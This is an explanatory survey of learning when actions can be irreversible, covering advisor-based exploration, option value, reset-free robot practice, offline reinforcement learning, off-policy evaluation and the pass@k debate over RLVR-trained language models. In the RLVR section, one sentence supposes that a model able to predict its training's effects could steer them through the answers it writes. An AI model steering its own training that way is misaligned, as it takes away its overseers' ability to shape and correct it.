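At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and starts following the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. In Heaven or Hell, each action is a trap under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates the first step and learns from the advisor's choice which hypothesis is true.

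Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor. In a problem without traps, an advisor who chooses at random meets the conditions, and the agent still learns the best action because it observes rewards. Plaut and colleagues' agent observes no rewards, so it aims only to match its mentor.

Kosoy states the bounds in terms of a discount factor γ. When γ is close to 1, the agent in effect plans about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The bound on its regret grows as H^(3/4), and the bound on its number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). For H = 10,000 these powers are 1,000 and 10, but the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the regret bound is not useful until H exceeds about a trillion. Plaut and colleagues also object that the result describes how regret depends on the discount factor, not how it changes over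 time.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner request a rollout, a demonstration of where a policy it chooses would lead. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what they call active regret grows as the square root of the number of steps T, and the number of demonstrated steps grows only as log T. For a million steps, these are 1,000 and about 14, before constants. In small grid worlds, the method outperformed two standard algorithms that never request help. However, the bounds depend on how much harm an irreversible action can do, and according to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, both become linear in T in the worst case. Rollouts also require a simulator or another way to try a policy without risk, whereas a mentor only has to show one action.

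### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists studied irreversible choices decades earlier, in cases where information arrives without anyone having to take the risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, developed the idea of quasi-option value described in the first section.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a simple version. A planner can build on wild land now, build in the next period, or leave it alone. Suppose building now earns 3 in the first period. In the second period, a developed site is worth 10 or −8, with equal odds, and an undeveloped one is worth 0.

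Building now is worth 3 + 1 = 4 on average. A planner who expects to learn nothing values waiting at 1, the average from building later, so they build now. But if the planner will learn the second-period value before deciding, waiting is worth 5, because they will build only if the site turns out to be worth 10. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, which is 4. It equals the loss of 8 that the planner can avoid by learning first, times its probability of one half.

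Building now can be the better choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If building now earned 5 in the first period instead of 3, the quasi-option value would still be 4, but building now would be worth 6 and waiting 5. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because another economist, A. Myrick Freeman, had confused the two quantities. Arrow and Fisher had argued only that ignoring future information biases the decision towards building, not that all irreversible development should be avoided.

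The case for waiting changes if building is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to look for oil. In the example above, suppose that developing a share c of the land reveals the second-period value. A pilot project is then worth 5 − c on average. Developing 1 percent is worth 4.99 and building everything is worth 4, while waiting is worth 1 because the planner would learn nothing. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often the more relevant case, because the main uncertainty is usually about what the wild land is worth. For example, biologists can study medicinal plants without any of the land being developed.

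Heaven or Hell is an extreme form of dependent learning because the agent's only possible experiment is to commit fully to an action. Waiting gives it no information, and it can't try 1 percent of an action. A mentor in effect turns the problem into one of independent learning. Learning the unknown gain in dual control is also dependent, but the farmer in that example could try a slightly different dose and go back the next year.

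### Robots that reset their own practice

Most robots learn by repeating a task, and a person usually puts the objects back after each attempt. Reset-free learning tries to remove the need for this person. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes several earlier approaches. Leave No Trace learns a second policy that restores the starting position, and stops an attempt if it predicts that the robot could not undo the result. Another group chose tasks that reset each other, and trained a robot hand for over 60 hours without human resets.

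Telrandhe and Sharma used the second approach with a low-cost robot arm. One policy moved a cube from a table to a tray, and another moved it back. If the cube ended up anywhere else, the robot called a person. Both policies were fixed, so the experiment tested whether practice could continue, not whether the robot improved.

In a ten-minute pilot, the robot succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts and needed help once. When the pilot ended, the robot had twice failed to lift the cube from the tray, and its rule allowed only another attempt. In October 2026, Telrandhe and Sharma used 51 minutes of robot time to compare this rule with one under which the robot called for help after two failures in a row.

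| Rule | Attempts that succeeded | Execution time spent on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying while the cube is within reach | 79% | 27% |
| Call for help after two failures | 66% | 36% |

The limit on retries showed no benefit, though the difference in time lost was not statistically significant. Attempts to place the cube right after a failure succeeded 8 times out of 13, about as often as other attempts, so most failures apparently left the robot no worse off. People spent most of the extra time under the second rule on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach.

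The robot's earlier actions also affected where each attempt began. The placing policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when a person set up the start, but in only 28 of 47 attempts in the continuous sessions. If its true success rate had been 60 percent in both settings, the chance of ten successes in a row would have been less than 1 percent. In an earlier test, the policy failed all five attempts because each one started with the arm wherever the last had left it. Telrandhe and Sharma fixed this by returning the arm to a standard position before each attempt.

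A robot that also improves through practice can mislead its evaluators in the same way. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models write control programs for a two-armed robot. The models practised each of five tasks for up to 12 hours and had to learn to reset the scene themselves. In every task except block stacking, practice ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row. An operator then set up ten new scenes per task to test the final program.

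Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes, and two succeeded in only four. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the resets. In a task where the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, Claude Opus 5's resets left the block more than 90 degrees from its target in 10 of 64 practice starts, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. A program that succeeded 30 percent of the time from these harder starts and 95 percent from the easier ones would succeed in 85 percent of those practice attempts but only 56 percent of the tests.

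The models also ruled out some of their own options. Of 116 test attempts that failed or only partly succeeded, 87 stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the model had chosen, typically after a single incident during practice. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, set the arm's maximum reach at 0.49 metres, although the arm could reach 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted. The program then failed in both test scenes that had a letter beyond that limit. Further practice could have restored these options, which were still physically available, but nothing in the procedure made the models retest old rules.

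Resets do not restore everything, either. The robots wore through their gripper pads during practice, and returning a squashed banana to its starting position does not undo the damage. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record human resets, backup controllers and blocked actions alongside the robot's learning. A robot described as learning without resets may still depend on a carefully prepared workspace or a person who steps in.

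## Learning and evaluating from another agent's record of choices

A learner can avoid the risks of practice by studying a record of what someone else did. Hospitals, factories and websites keep millions of such records, and a program that trains on them cannot harm a patient or wreck a machine while it learns. Computer scientists call this offline reinforcement learning. The data are off-policy, meaning that a policy other than the learner's produced them. They include results only for the actions the other agent chose, in the situations it reached.

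In the simplest cases, the learner and the recorded agent have the same options, and the learner lacks only information. But if the recorded agent's actions changed its later options, the record may leave out everything that would have followed from a different early choice.

### Values and Q-learning

Many of these programs learn by estimating values. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, discounted by a factor γ for each step. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value, called the greedy action.

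Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. When action a in state s gives a reward r and leads to state s′, the program moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This target depends on the program's own estimates for s′, a practice known as bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping can spread an error. Suppose γ is 0.9, r is 0, and s′ offers two actions. The record contains only the first, which is worth 1. The second is worth 0, but the program estimates it at 5. The target is then 4.5 instead of 0.9, and the error passes to the estimates for states that lead to s. An agent that acts for itself would soon try the second action, get nothing and lower its estimate. It corrects its overestimates this way, but its underestimates can last, as in the hot stove effect. An offline learner can't correct either kind of error.

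### Two learners with the same data

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things, but only one controlled where they went. Only that kitten learned to use its eyes properly. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) introduced a similar experiment for computer programs, called tandem reinforcement learning.

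Researchers paired two copies of the same Q-learning program, one active and one passive, each with its own neural network. The active agent played an Atari game for 200 million steps and stored the most recent million steps in a memory. Both agents trained on the same batches from this memory, in the same order. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. The passive agent played only during tests, and it did not learn from them.

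Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, although the same data were enough for the active agent. Halfway through training, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75 percent of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but much less similar for the others. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training went on.

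Suppose the active agent nearly always presses "left" in some state. The record then contains many results for "left" and few for "right". If the passive agent overrates "right", it will press that button during the test and reach states that the record hardly covers, where its estimates are even less reliable. If the active agent made the same mistake, the bad results would appear in its next batches of data. Both agents have the same buttons, so the passive one lacks only information. The passive agent did well at Pong, which has only three actions and many moments when the choice between them makes no difference.

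In a second version, the forked tandem, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent until it played well and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and they trained the copy on the original's games. Although the copy started with the same policy that generated its data, it quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

### What causes the failure

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping explained the performance gap between the active and passive agents. When they computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's estimates, the overestimation disappeared, but the gap shrank only a little. They also removed bootstrapping from the forked version by training the copy only to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions for the recorded data became accurate, but its play still collapsed. An evaluator who compared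 those predictions with the record would have missed this failure.

Coverage of the less common actions mattered more. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent acted at random more often. The game's own randomness, which sometimes repeated the previous action, didn't help because it added no new actions to the record. A larger memory mostly delayed the decline.

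The third factor was the network itself. A network calculates all its estimates from shared weights, so training on recorded actions also changes its estimates for other actions. This doesn't happen in a table, which has a separate entry for every state and action. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. When it shared all of the active agent's network except the last layer, and trained only its own last layer, it performed as well as the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the passive agent fails mainly because a flexible network extrapolates beyond a narrow set of data, and that bootstrapping makes the failure worse.

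The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50 percent.

But a small share of its own data is not always enough for the passive agent to match its partner. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) let the passive agent play 10 percent of the episodes, and both agents learned from all of them. Across 55 Atari games, the passive agent still did significantly worse. They found a similar loss in groups of ten agents that shared their data, a common way to explore more widely. In most games, the individual members did worse than a single agent that had produced all its own data. Choosing actions by majority vote among the ten often made up for the loss.

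### What offline methods have repaired

Newer methods keep the learner away from actions that appear rarely or never in the record. Some penalise it for departing from the recorded policy, some lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions, and others calculate their targets only from recorded actions. Any of these could stop the mistaken 5 in the earlier example from spreading. But if the unrecorded action really were worth 5, the learner would miss it.

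*Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* applies a similar idea to pricing. Its method considers every model that fits the data well and picks the decision with the best worst case across those models. Suppose a shop has always charged £10 and sold 50 items a week, and believes that each extra pound on the price would reduce weekly sales by between 2 and 8. Under the optimistic model, the best price is £17.50, which would bring in about £612 a week, but if the pessimistic model is right, the shop will sell nothing at that price. The price with the best worst case is £10, which brings in £500. Choosing it protects the shop from a costly error, but if the shop charges £10 every week, then like the farmer who stayed at the usual dose, it will never find out which model is right.

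Another remedy is to collect better data. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem experiment on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Its passive versions also did worse overall, because they exploited errors in the model and could not discover them. Training only on expert data made this worse, since experts rarely show what happens after a mistake. Data from deliberate exploration helped, although on two hard tasks, pure exploration produced too little relevant experience.

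Chen and colleagues also let a passive agent collect its own data whenever its model predicted its test runs much less accurately than the recorded ones. The agent then performed as well as the active agent, using new data equal to only about 6 percent of the original record. This fix is practical where the agent can practice safely, but it means the agent no longer learns entirely offline.

Better coverage doesn't guarantee that a method will learn a task. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They checked that the data covered what a good policy would need. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at one that involved moving eight cubes.

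Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. If every estimate depends on the estimate for the next step, information about a goal 1,024 steps away has to pass through 1,024 estimates, each of which can add an error. Updates that look 64 steps ahead reduce the number of estimates to 16. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) repeatedly split each recorded path in half and learn the shortest pieces first, which requires only 10 levels for 1,024 steps. On five of the hardest tasks in a standard benchmark, their method raised the best average score from 55 to 64 out of 100.

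*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon by training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. For example, if a robot needs a key 50 steps after fetching it, but its training counts only the rewards within ten-step segments, fetching the key looks like a waste of time.

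Published results may also make offline learning seem to need fewer fresh trials than it does. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that many researchers choose a method's settings by running the trained policies in the test environment, often without reporting how many runs. A hospital could not try dozens of treatment policies on patients to find the best settings. Jackson and colleagues compared ten methods on nine datasets with a limited number of trials, and none did consistently well.

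### When early choices control later ones

The tandem learners at least had data from an agent that was improving and could follow up on what it had just found. A record collected by a policy fixed in advance can be much less useful.

Suppose a robot faces a row of 20 doors, each with two levers. One lever opens the door, and the other ends the run. A robot that remembers its mistakes needs at most 21 runs to get through, because each failure reveals the right lever at one door. A robot that pulls levers at random gets through about once in a million runs, so even a very long record of its attempts may contain nothing about the last few doors.

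Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. With A actions, S states and H steps, even the best policy chosen in advance, without knowledge of the environment, may need a number of runs that grows as A to the power of S − 1 or H, whichever is smaller. In a simple bandit problem, where every option is available in every round, passive and active data collection are about equally effective. They differ in the multi-step problem because the agent's earlier actions determine which situations, and therefore which choices, it meets later.

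Xiao and colleagues also point out that the most promising results in offline learning almost always come from data collected by a slightly randomised version of a nearly optimal policy. A robot following such a policy would open most of the doors, and its record would be far more useful than the records a learner is likely to find in practice.

### Judging a new policy from old records

An evaluator may want to know how well a new policy would do before anyone uses it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the results of a different policy. A common method gives each recorded result an importance weight, which is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If π is the new policy, μ the old one, and r the reward for action a in situation x, the estimate from n records is

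(1/n) Σ [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × r.

Suppose a help-desk program answers each complaint with a refund or an apology. The old policy offers a refund 30 percent of the time, and the new one would do so 90 percent of the time. Of 1,000 recorded complaints, 300 ended in refunds, which satisfied 180 customers, and 700 ended in apologies, which satisfied 280. Each refund gets a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each apology gets a weight of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. The estimated share of customers the new policy would satisfy is (180 × 3 + 280/7)/1,000, or 58 percent.

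In a sequence of choices, the evaluator multiplies the weights of the individual choices. If the new policy takes some action with probability 0.9 at each of three steps and the old one with probability 0.3, a recorded run with that action at every step gets a weight of 27. Such runs make up 2.7 percent of the record but would make up 72.9 percent under the new policy. With ten steps, the weight is 59,049. The new policy would take the action at every step in 35 percent of runs, but only about one recorded run in 170,000 would do so. A record of 10,000 runs would probably contain none, and the estimate would then leave out about a third of the new policy's runs.

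The multiplication isn't always necessary. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) studies MDPs whose rules do not change over time. The evaluator can then instead compare how often each policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, regardless of the route. The paper shows that this makes evaluation feasible even from one long run. If the rules change over time, evaluation works only for policies similar to the old one.

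If a system's options depend on its history, the state must contain enough of that history to determine which options remain. States then recur less often, so the shortcut is less useful.

Two policies can also differ greatly in how often they reach each state. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) gives the example of a queue where the new policy attracts more customers. In a standard model, if the old policy kept the server busy half the time and the new one would keep it busy 80 percent of the time, a queue of ten is 44 times as likely under the new policy, and a queue of twenty is about 4,800 times as likely. These ratios are the weights given to those states in the old policy's data.

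### When the old policy never took an action

Importance weights require the old policy to give a positive probability to every action the new policy might take, in every situation where it might take it. This is called the overlap condition. If the old policy gives an action zero probability in some situation, the record contains no examples of that action in that situation to weight.

The formula still produces a number, but *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that it in effect gives every missing action a reward of zero, however much data the evaluator has. Suppose the help desk scores 0 for a satisfied customer and −1 for a dissatisfied one. A new policy would send 60 percent of complaints to a department that the old one never used and that leaves every customer dissatisfied. Its other choices would add −0.1 to its average. The policy's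 true average is −0.7, but the formula gives −0.1 because it counts every customer sent to that department as satisfied. If the scores were instead 1 and 0, a reward of zero would count all those customers as dissatisfied, so an arbitrary choice of scale can decide whether an untested option looks excellent or terrible.

More data from the same policy cannot reveal the effect of an action that the policy never takes. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that two worlds can produce identical records even though the missing action has different effects in each. The evaluator needs either an assumption that connects the missing action to recorded ones or a trial of the missing action.

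One cautious response is to evaluate only policies close to the old one, as *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests. If the help desk raises its refund rate from 30 to 36 percent, the weight is at most 1.2 for one step and about 6 for ten. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: forbidding unrecorded actions, predicting their rewards from similar ones, and limiting how often a policy may use them. They found the third particularly effective because it learned good policies, required little computation, and was easy to use.

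An evaluator can also report a range. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a policy's recorded actions contribute 0.5 to its average reward, and it would take an unrecorded action 20 percent of the time, then its value is between 0.5 and 0.7. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Sometimes the evaluator only needs to compare two policies. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows that if both would use an unrecorded software tool equally often in the same situations, the evaluator can find the difference between their values from the data without knowing either value.

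### Gaps that come from changing options

Actions are more often missing from the record when the choice set is endogenous, because one early choice can remove many later ones. Suppose the help desk can offer a refund only if it first asks for the receipt. If the old policy never asked, the record contains no refunds. The old policy gave zero probability to asking, but the new policy's whole advantage may come from the refund that follows. Ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 possible paths, and a policy that never takes one of the two actions at the first step leaves out 512 of them.

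The overlap condition therefore has to hold for histories as well as for single situations. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) states the condition this way for medical treatments and says that it is violated when treatment rules are nearly fixed or some sequences of treatment are very rare. For example, a doctor might often prescribe each of two drugs but never prescribe the second after the first has failed.

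An evaluator can also create a gap by discarding information about which options were available. Suppose the old help-desk policy asked for a receipt in half the cases. When it had a receipt, it offered a refund half the time and apologised otherwise. Without one, it always apologised. Refunds satisfied 60 percent of customers and apologies 40 percent. A new policy would ask equally often but always give a refund when it could. The record includes each reply and its result, but not whether the program had a receipt.

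The evaluator needs to know how well apologies work without a receipt, since those are the only apologies the new policy would make. But the 40 percent success rate is an average over all apologies, and a third of them came after a receipt. The success rate without a receipt could be anywhere from 10 percent, if every apology after a receipt succeeded, to 60 percent, if none did. The new policy could then satisfy between 35 and 60 percent of customers. The old one satisfied 45 percent, so the evaluator can't tell which is better.

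With enough data, adding a column showing whether a refund was possible would give an exact answer. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove the general rule that a published dataset may merge two histories only if each action would have the same weight in both. In the example, an apology has a weight of 0 with a receipt and 1 without, so the record must distinguish the two cases.

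Some options are missing from the record because they did not exist yet. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats new actions as harder than ordinary gaps, because they appear in no recorded situation. With an ordinary gap, such as an old policy that avoided refunds only for expensive goods, the evaluator could still look at refunds for cheap ones.

### Randomised records and fresh trials

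The simplest way to prevent gaps is to make the old policy occasionally act at random and record the probability of each choice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing all actions equally often gives the best worst-case accuracy when nobody knows which policy they will later want to evaluate. But a film service with 10,000 titles would then show each one only 0.01 percent of the time, mostly to people who don't want to see it. If the designer knows roughly which actions are promising, it is better to choose those more often.

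A small amount of randomness helps most with single choices. If a system with two options chooses at random 10 percent of the time, each option has a probability of at least 5 percent, and no weight exceeds 20. Over three steps, the weights multiply and the limit rises to 8,000.

The randomness must also come at the right step. If a help desk that never asks for receipts chooses its replies at random, it still never offers a refund, because refunds are not in its choice set. It has to randomise whether it asks for a receipt. If it asks in 5 percent of cases and then offers a refund in half of those, one case in 40 shows the result of asking for a receipt and offering a refund.

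Changes in the old policy can also sometimes provide data on actions that one version of it never chose. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers a system that chooses among actions 1, 2 and 3 in one batch of data and among 1, 2 and 4 in the next. The two batches together cover all four actions, but combining them works only if the actions' effects stayed the same. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops the idea that even a fixed rule may provide some evidence near its boundaries. If a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 600, it can compare applicants who scored 599 with those who scored 600, but this reveals little about applicants who scored 400.

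When old records contain too little relevant data, a few fresh trials may be more useful. In the three-step example, suppose runs that include all three actions earn a reward half the time, and other runs earn nothing. One fresh run with the new policy then gives about as much precision as 42 recorded runs. With ten steps, one fresh run gives as much as about 70,000 recorded runs.

A policy chosen after only a few trials can be the wrong one. Jackson and colleagues found policies with mediocre average scores that occasionally outscored all the steadier ones. When they tested several policies once each, adding more policies made them more likely to prefer one of the erratic ones.

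A fresh trial also has to start before the choice that closed the option. Once the help desk has closed a complaint, it can't ask that customer for a receipt, but it can ask the next one. A decision that comes only once, such as whether to build on a particular piece of wild land, has no next case to try.

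## Language models trained on their own attempts

The passive agents in the tandem experiments struggled because they learned from another agent's games. A large language model can avoid this problem by learning from its own answers. For maths and programming, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the model's code on tests. Training then adjusts the model's network to make the better answers more likely.

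In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had not first trained on worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

A language model can in principle write any text, so its choice set doesn't change during training. Only its information depends on its past actions, because it receives rewards only for answers it has written. In practice, what it can learn is limited by the answers it already tends to write, and training changes which answers those are. A model that could predict the effects of training could therefore influence them by choosing which answers to write.

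### The group-relative update

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If a group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The algorithm then adjusts the network to increase

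(1/G) Σ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The clip function removes the incentive to move ρᵢ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in one update. D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

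Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 (programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The rewards then contribute nothing to the network's update.

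A correct solution with a probability of 0.01 per attempt appears in 7.7 percent of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.99⁸), while one with a probability of 0.0001 appears in only 0.08 percent. DeepSeek's run went through its questions about 1.6 times, with 16 attempts at each question every time, so a solution this rare would probably never have appeared. The model can still improve on such a problem if what it learns from easier ones carries over.

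Some training systems save effort by discarding groups in which every answer got the same reward. *DAPO* (2025) reports that this method reached the same performance faster. But discarding groups cannot help with a problem the model never solves, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that it has a side effect on problems the model rarely solves. Wrong answers in groups where everything failed have an advantage of 0, so removing those groups sharply raises the average penalty for a wrong answer but hardly changes the average reward for a correct one. The model therefore learns mainly to avoid the mistakes it has made.

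### How one solution crowds out another

Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra, which it tries 10 percent of the time, or by geometry, which it tries 1 percent of the time. Both always work, and its other attempts all fail. A group of eight attempts has a 53 percent chance of including algebra but not geometry, and a less than 4 percent chance of including geometry but not algebra. Most updates that reward a success therefore reward only algebra. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, making algebra more likely can make geometry less likely, so that it appears in even fewer groups.

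The hot stove effect starts with a bad result, but a model can stop using geometry even if geometry has never given it a wrong answer. This won't necessarily happen, because updates also take probability from wrong answers, and some of that probability may go to geometry. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analyse a single update and show that correct answers missing from the group of attempts can gain or lose probability. The possible loss shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

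Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. If a model uses four methods equally often, the entropy is 1.39. If it uses one method 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17. Researchers usually measure the entropy of the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word).

Entropy often falls sharply during RLVR. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall, and that models whose entropy falls further also have less accurate confidence in their answers. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) finds that raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, only delays the fall.

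### What pass@k measures

If a model's success rate rises, it may have learned to solve new problems or may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving it many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is

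pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.01, pass@1 is 1 percent and pass@256 is 92 percent.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RLVR, solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 percent. The base model scores higher from seven attempts onward.

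A high pass@k does not prove that a model can reason its way to the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23 percent chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts and a 64 percent chance within 1,024. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1 percent success rate per attempt would fail that often about 8 percent of the time. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, but a user still has to recognise the correct one, which is easy with a checker and may be impossible without one.

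### The case that training concentrates existing abilities

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models with and without RLVR on maths, programming and problems with images. For maths, they used five base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models with RLVR did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

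Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while its pass@256 fell steadily. Six algorithms gave similar results. On the 2024 AIME, base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which uses the written solutions of a stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model at every k.

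Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in an easier test and found that the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Falling entropy was only part of the cause. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model did slightly better at large k but still fell behind the base model.

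*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the guesses. It counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning is also correct, and by that measure the trained models outperformed the base models at every k (the number of attempts per problem).

### Longer training and more attempts

Other researchers at NVIDIA replied that earlier training runs had been too short. According to the summary in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argued in their 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) that long training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

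*Scaling Up RL* describes such a run, in which NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems for roughly 16,000 GPU hours. To keep the model from settling on a few kinds of answer, NVIDIA penalised departures from a reference model and periodically replaced that reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These gains are large, but Yue and colleagues had not disputed that pass@1 improves.

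Liu and colleagues report that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem, and that its maths scores fell with further training. The model started improving again when they increased the number of attempts to 512. A solution with a probability of 0.0001 per attempt appears in 5 percent of groups of 512, compared with 0.16 percent of groups of 16.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested the ProRL model on 1,060 competition maths problems, after removing any that overlapped with another model's training data. The ProRL model led its base model by 11.4 percentage points with one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 points with 128, so prolonged training did not keep it ahead in maths when many attempts were allowed. The test did not include logic puzzles, where prolonged training had its largest effect.

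### Testing the crossovers again

Yang also questioned much of the earlier evidence. Pass@k estimates for 100 and 101 attempts use almost the same data, so one curve can cross another by chance and stay on the wrong side. When he required strong statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit, only one of nine public models met the standard, and only narrowly. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used.

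The other crossovers may still be real, because with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, the test would have confirmed a crossover as small as ProRL's apparent one only 14 percent of the time. Adding problems improves detection much more than adding attempts. In one case, about a million answers gave an 88 percent chance of detecting a deficit when spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49 percent when spread over 1,000.

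The limit on answer length also matters. Base models often write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. When one model with 1.5 billion parameters was compared with its trained version, there was no crossover at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off 31 percent of the base model's answers. There was a clear crossover at 32,000 tokens.

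On the 1,060 problems, both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at large k. Of two 7-billion-parameter models, one stayed ahead of its base model through 128 attempts and the other finished about level. RLVR therefore commonly leads to a crossover, but not always.

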